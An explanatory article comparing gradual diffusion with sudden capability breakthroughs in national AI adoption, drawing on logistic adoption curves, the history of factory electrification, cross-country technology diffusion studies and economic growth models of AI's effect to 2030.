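# Gradual Diffusion and Sudden Breakthroughs in National AI Adoption

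## What diffusion and breakthrough mean, and why they are compared

A country can build much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) without using it as widely as other countries do, as the United States shows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 only 33.0% of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. That ranked the country 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's quarterly figures. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) had already concluded that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad use.

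America's lead in the number of "notable" AI models is closer to a measure of prominence than of strength. The research organisation Epoch AI picks these models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. In strength, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

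A country can hope to gain from AI by spreading the technology through its firms, households and public bodies over years (diffusion), or by making or quickly exploiting a sudden jump in what the technology can do (a breakthrough). The practical reason for comparing them is that money and engineers that go to one are not available for the other. The comparison is slightly awkward, because a breakthrough is an event in the technology, whereas diffusion is a process in a population.

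### The basic terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A *breakthrough* is a large rise in capability, or a large fall in its cost, that happens within weeks or months. The definition includes cost because a model that is too expensive to run is of little use to most firms. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), reports that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99%. A fall of that size would be a breakthrough if it happened within a few months, but steady progress if it were spread over several years.

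*Adoption* is when one person, firm or institution decides to start using a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time. *Depth of use* is how often an adopter uses the technology and for how much of their work. A law firm that tries a chatbot once and a law firm that drafts every contract with one have both adopted AI, but the second uses it more deeply.

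A *general-purpose technology* improves steadily, is useful in most industries and leads to further inventions in them. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners first replaced steam power with electricity and later reorganized their factories around it. If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of its value lies in inventions and reorganization that other industries have yet to carry out.

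### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so that a plot of the share of adopters against time looks like a stretched letter S. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here t is time in years, and e is the constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt under present conditions. The speed of adoption is r, so while adopters are still few, their share multiplies by about e^r each year. The midpoint t0 is when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest.

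The shape follows from one assumption, that the number of new adopters depends on both how many people already use the technology and how many potential users remain. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again near the end, when hardly anyone is left to persuade.

In a country where K is 60%, r is 0.8 and t0 is year 5, the share in year 0 is 60 / (1 + e^4), or about 1%. It reaches 10% in year 3, 30% in year 5, 50% in year 7 and 59% in year 10. At the midpoint the share is growing at 12 percentage points a year (rK/4 in general), but between years 9 and 10 it gains little more than one point.

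A breakthrough in year 5 could change the curve in at least three ways. It may raise K, because AI becomes useful to people who had no use for it before. It may raise r, because the technology becomes cheaper or easier to fit into existing work. Or it may create a new product that starts its own curve near zero. The table shows the percentage of adopters in each case. The last column counts only users of the new product, which is assumed to have the same K and r as the old one.

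| Year | No breakthrough | Ceiling rises to 80% | Speed doubles to 1.6 | New product with its own curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 41 | 46 | 50 | 2 |
| 7 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 5 |
| 10 | 59 | 78 | 60 | 30 |

Use does not jump in year 5 in any column, although capability does. A higher ceiling adds only 5 points after one year and 19 after five. Doubling the speed instead puts the country 9 points ahead after one year, but by year 10 it is almost level with its old path because it has only reached the same level of use sooner. The new product looks like a failure for two years, even if it turns out to matter most. Breakthrough and diffusion are therefore not strict alternatives, because a breakthrough reaches most people through diffusion and changes the curve that diffusion follows.

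Something like this may have happened in East Asia. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that South Korea's share of AI users rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than its predecessors. In Japan, the share of users grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Models had by then become much better in Japanese. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. A chatbot that handles Japanese badly is nearly useless to someone who works only in Japanese, so it is plausible, though not established, that better performance in Japanese raised the ceiling. Microsoft credits this improvement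 with helping to drive the rise in use, but its evidence is that the two went up together, and it says Japanese national policies on AI were taking effect in the same period.

In any country, early figures on use are also a poor guide to where use will end up, because logistic curves with different ceilings can look almost the same at first. If a second country started at the same 1% and with the same speed, but had a ceiling of 30% instead of 60%, it would be at 4.7% in year 2, when the first country would be at 5.0%. An ordinary survey would miss that difference. By year 10, the second country would have levelled off just under 30%, while the first would be at 59%. For the same reason, a few quarters of faster growth cannot show whether a breakthrough raised the ceiling or only the speed. Any estimate of the ceiling, K, is also provisional, because the logistic curve assumes that the technology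 stays the same while it spreads, and AI does not.

### Capability, use, depth and effect

People arguing about AI often conflate four things: what it can do, who uses it, how deeply they use it, and what changes as a result. They then treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Benchmark scores measure capability. The most common international measure of use is the *AI user share*, Microsoft's estimate of the share of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft derives it from anonymised data from its own software and corrects for differences between countries in devices, operating systems, internet access and population. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as someone who works with one all day.

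The measure therefore doesn't capture depth of use, a limit that even Microsoft, which produces it, has overlooked. Microsoft wrote that "intensity of use" had increased among the leading economies, and cited as evidence that 26 economies now had more than 30% of their working-age people using AI. That figure counts users and doesn't show whether any of them use AI more. Records of what the same users do over time are better evidence of depth. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, as time passes, users turn to ChatGPT more frequently and give it more kinds of work, though the analysis covers individual plans and excludes accounts that companies buy for their staff.

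A hypothetical example shows how much depth of use matters. In one country, 60% of workers use AI, each for 1% of their working time. In another, 20% use it, each for 10% of their working time. The first country would rank far higher by share of workers using AI, but its workers use AI for only 0.6% of total working time, compared with 2% in the second.

Effect is a further step beyond use. The steps are easiest to follow in software. AI developers released much stronger coding models in late 2025 and early 2026, which was a change in capability. Microsoft counted 83,000 merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that its maintainers accept) involving AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a doubling about every two months. That growth mixes new adopters with heavier use by old ones. Over roughly the same period, uploads of code to GitHub, the site where many programmers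 store and share their work, rose 78% from a year earlier. This is closer to an effect, but code is an intermediate good, so more of it does not establish that anyone has better software or a higher income.

The four do not always arrive in order. Barhoumi and colleagues note that if investors come to expect very fast growth from AI, interest rates can rise and government debt can become harder to carry before productivity improves. This could affect even a country that neither builds nor uses much AI.

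### Two views of what decides national outcomes

In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI*, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford University, argued that great powers rise and fall by how well they use general-purpose technologies across many industries. This process is slow, and the country that invents a technology first does not necessarily gain the most from it. Ding contrasted this view with the older idea that national power comes from a *leading sector*, a new, fast-growing industry in which one country hopes to dominate innovation and profit. A government that believes in leading sectors will fund advanced research and a small pool of top experts, while one that believes in diffusion will train large numbers of ordinary engineers and tie universities more closely to industry. Ding based his argument on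 earlier industrial revolutions and suggested that AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to show.

The opposing view that matters most for AI is that AI could take over the work of AI research, that better systems would then build better systems, and that capability could rise so fast that a country slightly ahead would pull away before ordinary diffusion had time to matter. This is not really the leading-sector view, since it does not depend on the profits of any one industry. Barhoumi and colleagues consider such feedback possible and potentially powerful, but they say a runaway is not inevitable, because each discovery may be harder than the last and someone still has to check the results.

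Much of the dispute is about how much a small number of users can accomplish. Whether a third or two thirds of the population uses a chatbot would matter little if a few laboratories with very capable systems could produce new medicines, materials and weapons largely by themselves, but it would matter a great deal if the gains come only when hospitals, builders and tax offices change how they work. Most discoveries also have to be adopted before they have an effect, as a new medicine does nothing until doctors prescribe it. However, a system that could take on a job much as a new employee does would require fewer changes to the workplace, and could shorten the delays on which the case for diffusion relies.

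In December 2025 the IMF brought together about 50 of its staff, AI experts and economists to discuss two futures with the same rapid progress in AI capability. In one, regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and missing skills slow the spread of AI. In the other, it spreads quickly and almost everywhere. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants expected the fast spread to bring stronger growth over five years and earlier, wider job losses. These expectations were structured judgements rather than measurements. Because capability was the same in both futures, the exercise could not show what a jump in capability would add at a given pace of diffusion.

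### What each kind of evidence could show

Only economic history provides completed cases, in which we can trace a technology's adoption from start to finish and see how early and late adopting countries fared. These cases could show whether national power went with inventing a technology or with using it widely. But there are few of them, and none involves a technology that could design its own successor, as AI might.

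Growth models can show which assumptions would have to hold for a research-driven jump to outpace diffusion, and how sensitive the result is to them, but they cannot show that those assumptions are true. Forecasts draw on knowledge that has not yet reached the statistics, and anyone can check them against what happened once their dates have passed. A poor forecasting record would also be informative, particularly if most of the errors were in the same direction.

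Researchers can use surveys and usage data to place firms, households and countries on the curve, though the problem with early figures described above still applies. To learn about AI's effects, they need studies of output and jobs. The studies that best isolate these effects give AI to some workers at random and withhold it from others. Even a large gain in such a trial may not carry over to a whole economy, where other tasks become the bottleneck and competitors adopt the same tools.

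Case studies of sudden advances provide the most direct evidence on breakthroughs, because they can show what else changed after an advance and how long it took. They are subject to selection bias, since people write up the famous advances and forget the ones that led nowhere. Comparing countries is the natural way to study whether public enthusiasm or state direction leads to wider use of AI. But countries with enthusiastic publics and active governments often also differ from others in income, schooling and internet access, and people may become enthusiastic about AI because they already use it.

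## What earlier technologies show about spread and national power

### How factories changed over to electricity

American factories used electric motors for decades before the motors made them much more productive. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when economists were puzzled that computers had filled offices without raising measured productivity. A dynamo is an electric generator, but David used the word for the whole system of generators, wires and motors. *Computer and Dynamo*, another of his essays comparing the two, called such technologies "general purpose engines".

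Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb by 1879 and was selling electricity from central stations in London and New York by 1882. But in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to a figure from David repeated in the blog post *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Their share did not pass half until around 1920. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and concludes that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise.

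In a steam-powered factory, as Cal Newport describes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, one central engine turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines. The building had to suit the shafts, so owners lined machines up beneath them, put the ones that needed the most power near the engine, and stacked floors to keep the shafts short. The shafts turned even when only a few machines were working, and one broken bearing could stop a whole department.

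Factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping everything else. That saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. Later they divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft (group drive). They then put a separate motor on every machine (unit drive), which made the shafts unnecessary. Builders could now put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a repair to one machine no longer stopped its neighbours. Much of the gain came from these changes, and would have been missed in a survey of only whether owners used electricity.

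David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Unit drive was most profitable in a new building, and few owners would knock down a serviceable one to get it. Expanding industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, therefore adopted it first. If factories last 40 years and owners install unit drive only when they build, a quarter of the factories in a stagnant industry would have it after ten years. In an industry growing at 5% a year, the share would be 54%, because owners would also build factories to expand. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which took large power stations and regional grids, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it.

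In the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. By comparing industries, David linked about half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motor capacity. This is a correlation, and rising wages also gave owners a reason to reorganise their factories. The step-by-step account of changes on the factory floor is stronger evidence than the statistics.

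David stressed that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent, so they need not take forty years. A country with fewer old factories, or with cheap power from the start, could have made the change faster.

### Adoption lags and use across countries

David's account covers one technology in one country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. (The average was 47 years in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which gives the fullest account of the method.)

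These adoption lags are estimated from the shape of each country's usage curve rather than from records of first use. Use of a new technology rises steeply just after it arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have adopted it recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated American lag is 25 years.

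The method often fails, and Comin and Hobijn kept only 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs for which they had enough data. They discarded most of the others because the estimated adoption dates were more than ten years before the technology was invented. In some of these cases, wars or decolonisation had distorted the curve. The 45-year average is therefore a fair indication of scale, but the estimated lag for any one country is less reliable.

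The lag before countries adopt a new technology has shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that the technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start it. Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever, because the lag would reach zero.

The United States and Britain invented most of the major technologies and also adopted them early, so the benefits of adopting can be separated from those of inventing only by looking at other countries, such as Japan. In Comin and Hobijn's data, Japan was as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but its lags for twentieth-century technologies were shorter than the average for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. Its income per head rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 26% above it in 1980. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan followed a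 similar course later. They were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as OECD countries did. Faster adoption could be partly a result of growth, since richer countries can afford new machines sooner. In Comin and Hobijn's model, adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

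Countries differ in how much they use a technology as well as in when they adopt it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extends the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separates these two differences. A longer adoption lag shifts a country's curve to the right, so the country reaches every level of use later. Lower "intensity of use" shifts the curve down, so the country uses less of the technology even in the long run. Intensity here covers both how many producers use a technology and how much each one uses, so it is broader than depth of use. The paper adjusts for income because richer countries buy more of everything.

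The table gives their results for some of the technologies, with the intensity figures converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity in the average country (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
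| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, and fell faster outside the West. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology from 1980, the lags are about 11 and 15 years, so the gap shrank from about four decades to four years. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology widened. Fitted intensity of use in non-Western countries drops from 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820 to 25% for one from 1980.

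That second trend is much looser than the first. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the table shows smaller gaps for computers and phones than for cars, though the set of countries differs by technology. Comin and Mestieri also tested for a single break around 1860, but a steady decline fitted better, and their conclusions about income held either way. In their model, differences in lags and intensity together account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Lags explain much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and intensity explains much of it in the twentieth.

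*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use of a given technology converge by about 4% a year. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can hold if late adopters catch up for a while and then level off below the leaders. The paper also found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow the logistic curve when one measures how much people use them, and not just how many people do.

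A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer digital and energy technologies, bringing the total to 31. It found an average lag of 41 years, and intensity in developing economies was 53% of that in advanced ones, so the broad pattern does not depend on the original selection of technologies.

### Ding's theory and its rival

These studies mostly compare rich countries with poor ones. Jeffrey Ding instead asks which of several rich rivals becomes the most powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he developed the theory outlined in his 2022 interview and tested it on three industrial revolutions. Both his theory and the leading-sector theory treat new technology as a cause of shifts in power, but they predict different patterns in the historical record.

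| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
| How a country gets ahead | It innovates first and keeps most of the profit | It spreads the technology more widely than its rivals do |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, including old ones |
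| Institutions that matter most | Leading research laboratories, and firms and finance suited to the new industry | Broad engineering education, common standards, close links between universities and firms |

Ding emphasises the last row most. Before a brewery or a shipyard can use a general-purpose technology, someone who knows both the technology and the trade has to adapt it, so he wants countries to train many ordinary engineers. If their training is standardised, firms can know what skills they are hiring, and engineers can apply solutions from one industry in another.

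The usual leading-sector account of Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 centres on cotton, which grew extraordinarily fast and came to dominate British exports, often with steam power as a secondary factor. Ding gives more weight to the mechanisation of many trades, which cheaper iron and better machine tools made possible. Steam engines added little to productivity growth before about 1830, so they cannot explain Britain's early lead. Britain's advantage was a large supply of mechanics and instrument-makers who could install, repair and improve machines on the spot. It did not have the best scientific institutions. France had elite engineering schools such as the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794.

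**The United States and Germany, about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led the science-based chemical industry. Its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities trained the best chemists. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits interchangeable manufacture, the use of specialised machine tools to make parts exact enough to fit any copy of the product. American firms extended the method from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles, farm machinery and finally cars. The land-grant colleges, which Congress began to fund in 1862, trained many mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on common standards for things like screw threads.

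David dates electricity's large gains in American factories to the 1920s, after the United States had already passed Britain. Electricity therefore cannot have caused the overtaking, even though it's the technology people most often associate with the period.

**Japan and the United States, about 1960 to 2000.** By the mid-1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own. It did not, which is evidence against the view that leading sectors decide such contests. Japanese productivity growth slowed after about 1990, while American retailers, banks and other users of computers kept reorganising around them. Ding points to American universities, which had built up computer science departments faster than Japanese ones and supplied software engineers to the whole economy. He also compared many countries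 statistically and found that those with better software education tended to use computers more.

### How far the theory can be trusted

Three cases are very few for a theory of world power, and each has other plausible explanations. Britain had cheap coal and an empire. The United States had a continental market and abundant resources. Japan's share and land prices crashed in the early 1990s and a long banking crisis followed, which would have slowed its growth regardless of what its universities taught. Ding's defence is that, besides the outcome of each case, he checked when the gains arrived, which industries they came from and what the losing country's institutions were like. This gives him more than three observations, but all of them depend on his judgement.

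Classifying technologies is a bigger problem. Machine tools were themselves a new industry, so a supporter of the leading-sector theory could claim them as evidence. Electricity is a general-purpose technology by almost any definition, but electrical equipment was also a leading sector in which Germany and the United States both excelled. The choice of period matters too. Ding's second case ends in 1914, and if it ended in 1930, electrification would explain much more of the outcome. When the analyst decides afterwards which technology mattered, there is some risk that the theory will fit whatever happened. Naming the technology and the institutions in advance would be a better test. Ding has done this, using the same reasoning to doubt that China is as close to overtaking the United States as its research output suggests.

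Comin and Mestieri's results only partly support Ding. They make it plausible that how much a country uses a technology matters more than when it first gets it. But the large gaps they measured are between Western countries and the rest. Differences among Britain, Germany and the United States were smaller, and the data cannot show that these differences decided which country led.

Some technologies have also changed the balance of power while hardly spreading at all. A few organisations built the first nuclear weapons, which mattered at once, without anyone having to retrain the workforce or redesign offices. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 and became a nuclear rival to the United States, a much richer country where factories and homes used most other technologies far more widely. Ding could fairly answer that his theory is about long-run economic power, and that the Manhattan Project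 drew on industries and engineers that America had taken decades to build up. The Soviet economy did eventually fail to keep pace, but that took some forty years, which is little comfort to a government worried about the next five. The nuclear case applies to AI only if a small number of users can get decisive military value from a system before others can copy or counter it.

### From electricity to AI

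In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) drew on this history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society through the same slow channels as earlier general-purpose technologies, and expect people and institutions to stay in control of how it does. The term doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

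In this argument, a new technology goes through four stages between the laboratory and the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Firms turn it into products. Individuals adopt the products and learn what they are useful for. Finally, organisations, industries and sometimes laws adapt. In an interview that O'Reilly published, Narayanan called this last stage the most time-consuming and used factory electrification as his example. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to speed up adaptation.

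Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers the objection that AI is already spreading at record speed by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. Companies can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they note that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently only doubled that number. In a survey of American doctors, a majority used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

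These figures fit Comin and Mestieri's pattern of quick arrival and shallow use, but they describe an early period. By mid-2026 a third of working-age Americans used generative AI. The figure for thinking models is also mixed evidence of shallow use. According to the guide, their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right model for users automatically. A change in the product removed a barrier that had looked like human habit, without anyone reorganising a workplace.

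The guide also states that the thesis does not depend on AI capabilities stalling. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make people more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make them less so. This position is consistent, but it means that capability results alone can't test the thesis. A test needs evidence of what organisations do with AI after a jump in capability, and how soon they do it.

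In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. They thought the field was nowhere close to it. They also argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems' technical design. In a footnote to the guide, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

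Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) revised the 2025 position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They now call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected AI agents' research papers. They say AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work such as research. They still hold the central claim from 2025, that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

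The larger change is in what Kapoor and colleagues want done about bottlenecks. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies, and are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds drugs faster, so they ask whether trials could be sped up too, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. This makes the new version less of a forecast than the old one. If bottlenecks can be reformed, the delay is partly a choice and could differ between countries.

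### Does software need new factories?

The comparison with electricity is weakest on the strongest part of David's explanation, which is that factory owners waited because their buildings had decades of life left. A law firm can start using a better model without replacing its building. The essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says the World Wide Web spread so fast in the 1990s because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place, and it likens AI to the web in this respect. Adoption lags had already fallen to six years for the internet. Much of the equipment that an AI user needs is a phone or a laptop. Suppliers still have to build, because heavy use requires data centres and electricity, so the construction delay has moved from users to suppliers.

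Unlike the electric motor, AI may also do some of the work of adapting a firm to use it. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's old database, convert the records and produce the training manual. In Ding's terms, it could replace some of the engineers a country would otherwise have to train, which would weaken the advantage of countries with broad technical education.

How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. A hospital might need ten years to make full use of AI. If eight of those years are technical work and AI removes nearly all of it, the hospital would need only a little over two. If only two are technical and the rest go to approvals, liability questions and negotiations with staff, it would still need eight. The guide cites air traffic control as a warning because it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.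 The guide also says that AI often speeds up parts of a workflow that weren't holding it back, because earlier waves of technology have already dealt with the easy parts.

New firms could shorten the wait in some industries. In David's account, expanding industries electrified first because they were building anyway. A new software company, accountancy practice or design studio can organise itself around AI from its first day, and if it is much cheaper than its older competitors, it can take their customers before they finish reorganising. AI would then spread through a country as new firms replaced old ones, and countries that make it easy to start and close businesses would have an advantage. This works less well for courts, schools and tax offices, which face few new competitors.

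Other critics reject the comparison itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. As the logistic curve shows, technologies that later behaved very differently can all start slowly. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal technology" brings to mind smartphones and the internet, which did not automate such a wide range of tasks. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Niall Kishtainy (2025) expects AI's full economic effect to take time, as with steam and electricity, but notes that general-purpose technologies often bring a new "method of invention". If AI does that unusually well, it could improve both itself and the tools for putting it to use while it is still spreading, which would make the analogy weaker.

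A participant in the forum discussion reports that Narayanan has said he would change his mind if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Programmers have come closest to having one. Their agents work on text, and tests catch many of the mistakes. A project's maintainers can accept the result the same afternoon without a new building or a change in the law, which few hospitals or tax offices can do.

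## What growth models say about capability and use

If programmers can use a new AI model the afternoon it is released while hospitals need years, its effect on national income depends on how much of the economy can adopt it as quickly as programmers do. Growth models quantify this relationship.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He calculated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade, so it comes to less than 0.07% a year. His method rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes:

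productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks affected by AI from ratings, made partly with GPT-4, of how many of each task's activities AI could do. Tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities made up 20% of American work, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision (software that interprets images) had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks it could do within ten years, and Acemoglu applied that figure to all AI. The share of tasks affected is therefore 20% × 23%, or 4.6%.

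He estimated the saving by averaging two trials, in which AI made people about 40% faster at writing tasks and 14% faster at customer service. The average, 27%, applies only to labour, which is a little over half of total costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives 0.66%.

The result is small in large part because it assumes that firms adopt AI for only 23% of the exposed tasks. If they adopted it for 30%, the gain would be about 0.9%. At 50% it would be 1.4%, and at 100%, 2.9%. The gain also rises in proportion to the average saving per task. When Acemoglu added a third trial, in which programmers finished a job 56% faster, his estimate rose to 0.89%.

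The 23% depends on whether automation pays, not on how slowly people change their habits, so a large fall in the cost of AI could raise it quickly. Acemoglu acknowledged that computer vision might be a poor guide to other kinds of AI, and there is some reason to think it is, since one chatbot can do many different tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. The trials also used early systems, ChatGPT-3.5 for the writers and an assistant that ran on a version of GPT-3 for the programmers.

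Acemoglu thought his estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Trials tend to pick tasks with a clear measure of success, which AI learns easily, and roughly adjusting for harder tasks cut his estimate to 0.53%. He also ignored the cost of reorganising firms, which the history of electricity suggests is large. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because firms would also invest more. He put the rise in GDP at about 0.9% to 1.6%, depending on how much capital firms add.

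On the other side, he left out useful new tasks that AI might create. He also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. The second omission is harder to defend now that AI does part of the work of AI research. His calculation is therefore best read as an estimate of what doing existing tasks more cheaply would add, at 2023 levels of capability and a low rate of adoption.

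### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic's institute published a model that separates capability from use more cleanly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe AI's path to 2030 with five quantities:

- the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- diffusion across those tasks, meaning the share of occasions on which people or firms actually use AI for them
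- the productivity gain on each of those occasions
- the split between automation, where AI does the task alone, and augmentation, where it helps a worker
- the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated

Their "diffusion" combines how widely AI is used with how much each user relies on it. If half of all law firms use AI, each for a fifth of its contract reviews, diffusion across contract review is 10%. That is also the starting value they chose for the whole economy in mid-2026.

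The gain in total factor productivity is approximately the labour share of income (60%) times the first three quantities. In the substantial scenario this is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a productivity gain of 57%.) Automation and new tasks hardly affect the total gain but strongly affect who receives it.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
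|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (% of all work) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Diffusion across those tasks (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain where AI is used (%) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| AI use that is automation (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In this model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and the substantial and extreme scenarios assume that they find it harder to switch occupations than job-seekers have in the past.

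| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Total factor productivity, % above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Average wage, % above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Cognitive wage, % above or below that path | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
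| Other wages, % above that path | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Labour share of income, % | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and don't offer them as predictions, though the median answers in their survey of American adults imply something close to the substantial scenario. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's, with AI doing 4% of all work (20% × 20%) compared with his 4.6%.

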